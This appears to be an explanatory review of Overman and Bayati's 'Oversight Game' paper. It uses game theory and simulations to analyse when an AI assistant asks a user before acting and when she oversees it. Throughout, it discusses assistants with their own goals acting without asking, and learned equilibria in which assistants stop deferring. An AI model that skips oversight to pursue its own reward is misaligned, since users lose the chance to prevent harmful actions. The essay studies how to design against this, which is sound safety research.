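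The assistant buys the flight in three of the four cases, with the same payoffs each time, so the potential must be the same in all three. If the assistant stops asking a user who oversees, it gains 5, so the potential must be 5 higher when it buys the flight than when she cancels. But if the user stops overseeing an assistant that asks, she loses 10, so the potential must also be 10 lower. Both can't be true, so a potential exists in this one-step game only if the flight is worth exactly the same to both of them. The theorem therefore doesn't protect the user from an assistant on commission until someone changes its rewards.

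### One reward for both

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the assistant and the user the same reward. The potential is then the value they share, and anything that benefits one benefits the other by definition. Overman and Bayati build this reward from three penalties:

- λ if the assistant carries out an unsafe action
- c_ask if the assistant asks
- c_over if the user oversees

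The designer needs a list of unsafe actions and an estimate of the effort involved, but doesn't need to know what goal the AI originally learned. Overman and Bayati have in mind users who know less than the AI, such as an amateur programmer who couldn't write the code but can see that it shouldn't delete important files.

By Theorem 2, the pair of policies with the highest shared value never takes an unsafe action if overseeing can always produce a safe action or a shutdown and the penalty λ is large enough. Among equally safe pairs, it also involves the least asking and overseeing. The pair is an equilibrium because neither party could raise the shared value by changing its policy alone.

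How large the penalty must be depends on how likely unsafe policies are to cause harm. If every unsafe pair of policies has at least a probability η of causing a violation, the paper's condition is

λ > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η)

where γ is the weight on the next step compared with the current one. Suppose asking and overseeing each subtract 0.1 and γ is 0.99. The penalty then has to exceed 20 if every unsafe pair is certain to cause a violation, and 200 if the chance could be as low as 10%. A penalty of 50, as in the paper's experiments with simple grids, meets the first requirement but not the second. The best policies may still be safe with a smaller penalty than the formula requires, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

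None of the three penalties depends on how well the assistant does its job, and a shutdown counts as safe. Theorem 3 therefore limits how much performance can suffer. If each correction sets the original task back by at most ε compared with what the assistant would have done, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 10, the entire reward for reaching the goal in one of the grids. The limit allows for a correction at every step, so the actual loss should be much smaller if the user rarely intervenes. It doesn't apply if she shuts the assistant down.

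### When interests differ slightly

Overman and Bayati also give two weaker guarantees for when the assistant's and user's interests differ slightly. The first applies when the assistant's value and the user's never differ by more than δ. If the assistant then gains more than 2δ by acting instead of asking, the user must gain as well. With δ = 0.5, a gain of 3 for the assistant means a gain of at least 2 for the user, but a gain of 0.8 for the assistant could leave the user slightly worse off.

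The second guarantee starts from the reward at each step. Suppose both parties receive a shared reward, plus a private reward or penalty of at most κ. If the assistant gains by acting alone, the user can't lose more than

4κ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this is 400 times κ, because small differences can add up over many steps. If κ is 0.5, she could lose up to 200, which is equivalent to four violations.

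A simulation with private penalties of this size went much better than the guarantee required. The assistant alone lost 0.05 for asking, the simulated user alone lost 0.5 for overseeing, and they shared a penalty of 50 for a violation. After training, there were no violations. The assistant asked at about 40% of steps, and the user oversaw at about 32%. But their private interests concerned only effort, so neither could profit from a violation, whereas an assistant on commission could.

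### Two equilibria

Theorem 2 describes the best pair of policies, but the assistant and the user may not find it. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of causing a violation with a penalty of 50, and asking and overseeing each subtract 0.1 from the reward. If the assistant asks and the user oversees, she always prevents the violation. The table shows the expected reward, which is the same for both.

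| | User trusts | User oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant acts | −5.0 | −5.1 |
| Assistant asks | −5.1 | −0.2 |

The best result is for the assistant to ask and the user to oversee. But if the user trusts the assistant, it wastes 0.1 by asking, and if the assistant acts alone, the user wastes 0.1 by overseeing. Acting and trusting is therefore also an equilibrium, even though it loses 25 times as much.

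Theorem 1 holds in both equilibria. If the user trusts the assistant, acting instead of asking raises the reward for both of them from −5.1 to −5. Given that she trusts it, the assistant hasn't harmed her by acting, but they are both 4.8 worse off than they could have been.

The two parties can also get stuck with too much oversight. If the chance of a violation is only 0.3%, the average loss is 0.15 when the assistant acts without asking and the user trusts it, compared with 0.2 when the assistant asks and the user oversees. But once they are asking and overseeing, either one raises the loss to 0.25 by switching alone. If the assistant stops asking while the user still oversees, for example, her effort is wasted and the risk remains.

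This matters for the claim that the assistant and the user can learn to cooperate. Leonardos and colleagues prove that if each party in a Markov potential game keeps adjusting its policy to improve its own value, they will get close to an equilibrium, but not that it will be the best one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) shows that even when everyone shares the same reward, an equilibrium can be worse than the best outcome by any amount. Together, Theorem 2 and the convergence result show that a safe equilibrium exists and that learning leads to some equilibrium, but not that it leads to the safe one.

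In the example with a 10% risk, the assistant and the user are still likely to reach the better equilibrium. The assistant does better by asking whenever the user oversees more than 2% of the time, because a 2% chance of avoiding a loss of 5 makes up for the 0.1 it gives up by asking. The user does better by overseeing whenever the assistant asks more than 2% of the time. They will reach the better equilibrium if both start above 2% and drift into the worse one if both start below it.

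Random exploration also helps. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, parties that learn separately and sometimes try actions at random tend to reach the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, roughly the safer choice for someone unsure what the other will do. In this one-step game, the better of the two equilibria is always risk-dominant.

The margin is narrower when the expected damage is smaller. If the chance of a violation is 1%, the expected damage is 0.5, and the assistant should ask only if the user oversees more than 20% of the time. If a user stepped in only 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did, an assistant that learned from experience would stop asking her. But both would do better if it asked and she paid attention.

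The result can also depend on where the players start. In an example from *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), two players with a shared reward choose among three actions. Both start with a 60% chance of choosing the action that leads to a worse equilibrium, and two standard learning algorithms settle on that equilibrium. The paper's proposed method reaches the best equilibrium from the same starting point.

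Other learning rules favour the best outcome in the long run. Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapt one called log-linear learning to games with many steps. The parties take turns reconsidering their choices. Each usually picks the better action given what the other is doing, but sometimes makes a mistake, and serious mistakes are rarer than small ones. Suppose each extra unit of reward makes an action twice as likely. In the 10% example, the parties would then spend about 28 times as long asking and overseeing as acting and trusting. A designer can program an assistant, but not its user, to learn this way.

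It may be easier to change the order of moves. The worse equilibrium exists because the user has to choose before she knows whether the assistant has asked. If she sees the request first, she loses 0.2 by overseeing and 5.1 by trusting, so she oversees. An assistant that expects this will ask. Ordinary approval prompts work this way, but a user who turns them off has chosen to trust in advance, and an assistant that learns from such users has no reason to ask.

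*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) keeps the simultaneous choice but counts the effort of overseeing only if the assistant asks. With the numbers in the table, the user would then have no reason to prefer trusting, because overseeing would make no difference if the assistant acted and would leave the user 4.9 better off if it asked.

### What the simulated assistants learned

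In the main grid experiment, the researchers marked some squares as dangerous after a program had learned to cross the grid, including some on its usual route. An assistant then learned when to ask, and a simulated user separately learned when to oversee. When the assistant asked and the user oversaw at the same time, a random safe move replaced the program's choice. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, and the rate of intervention fell from about 50% to 28.2%. The program still reached its goal, but by a less efficient route, because the replacement moves were random and the shared reward gave almost no credit for doing the original task well.

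A simpler safeguard would also have prevented the violations. Given a list of dangerous squares, a filter can block every move onto them without anyone asking. Overman and Bayati reply that such filters give an AI no sense of when to defer. Their argument is stronger when the user knows something a designer couldn't have put on a list, such as whom she has invited to a party.

Their second experiment includes a case like this. It uses 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark of tasks in which an AI with access to tools might do harm. In one, a user asks an assistant to give everyone she invited by email access to a smart lock, starting at 8 p.m. There is an 80% chance that the assistant admits someone she didn't invite and, because she gave no end time, a 75% chance that it leaves guests with permanent access. Completing the task is worth 30, each mistake subtracts 40, and asking and overseeing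 subtract 3 each.

If the assistant always acts and the user always trusts it, the expected total is −32. If the assistant asks and the user oversees at every step, it is about −18. They do best by intervening only at the two risky steps. The paper gives a total of about 21 for this, but that figure appears to leave out part of the effort. Each intervention subtracts 6, and there is a 30% chance that the first one ends the task early, for a reward of 6. Including these brings the total to between 10 and 13, still much better than either alternative.

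Claude Opus 4.5 turned all 144 scenarios into decision processes like this one, with about ten states each. Two copies of Qwen3, a 30-billion-parameter language model, then played the assistant and the user. They trained separately on 114 scenarios, and the researchers tested them on the other 30. The table shows how often the copies intervened, averaged over ten runs.

| | Assistant asked | Simulated user oversaw |
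|---|---|---|
| Risky steps, start of training | About 85% | About 85% |
| Risky steps, after training | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps, start of training | 40–50% | 40–50% |
| Safe steps, after training | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The models mostly learned not to intervene at safe steps. They already intervened at most risky steps, partly because their instructions were to do so when a task was ambiguous or an action might be risky. The step descriptions also contained strong hints. For example, the description of the step for setting the guests' access included the fact that the user had given no end time.

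The models therefore started far from the worse equilibrium, in which the assistant always acts and the user always trusts. In the smart-lock scenario, the assistant gains from asking once the user oversees more than about 10% of the time, and the simulated user was overseeing more than 80% of the time. The experiment shows that learning can improve on a good start, but it only weakly tests whether learning can escape the worse equilibrium. The paper calls the ten runs "successful", and any unsuccessful runs would be worth checking for signs of that equilibrium.

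The convergence theorem also doesn't strictly cover this experiment. It assumes that each party improves its expected total reward and can set the probability of every action in every state separately. The language models learned only from the immediate reward at each step, and changing one of their choices can change many others. The results are therefore evidence that the method can work outside the theorem's assumptions.

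### How much alignment the shared reward assumes

In the main experiments, the assistant and the simulated user received the same reward, so their interests could not conflict. Overman and Bayati see this as a model for designers to follow. The original AI can have any goal, because the layer around it has its own reward. But this works only if the part that decides whether to ask pursues the layer's reward rather than the AI's original goal. If the AI makes that decision itself and still pursues the commission, it will act without asking. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that designers would have to specify the rewards carefully, and that making a highly capable AI obey the layer would be a significant technical challenge.

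Both experiments used a simulated user instead of a person, and it differed from real users in ways that make cooperation easier. Overman and Bayati say that people stop giving useful answers when an AI asks too often, but their model represents this only as a fixed penalty for each request. The hundredth intervention therefore works as well as the first, which was not true of Anthropic's testers. The simulated user also read a description of every step, without penalty, before choosing whether to oversee it, while real users delegate partly to avoid that work.

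The user and the assistant also need a safe setting to learn in, because they make mistakes before they cooperate. Overman and Bayati think this is manageable when the user is an expert who can reliably correct the assistant, such as a doctor who uses it for paperwork. It is harder when the user can't do the task herself. Her only way to prevent a disaster may be to stop all progress, which could teach the assistant not to ask. Overman and Bayati suggest that future work look for the least disruptive safe action in such cases.

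In the Oversight Game, even an attentive expert can't stop an assistant that doesn't ask. Real users often can, as when Claude Code's users interrupt it. With the numbers from the one-step example, a user who could stop any action would lose only 0.1 by overseeing, and the assistant wouldn't need to ask. But if only one step in a hundred were risky and she couldn't tell which, she would lose 10 by overseeing them all. If the assistant asked at the risky step and she oversaw only when asked, the loss would be 0.2. An override that works without a request is therefore most valuable as protection against an assistant that fails to ask.
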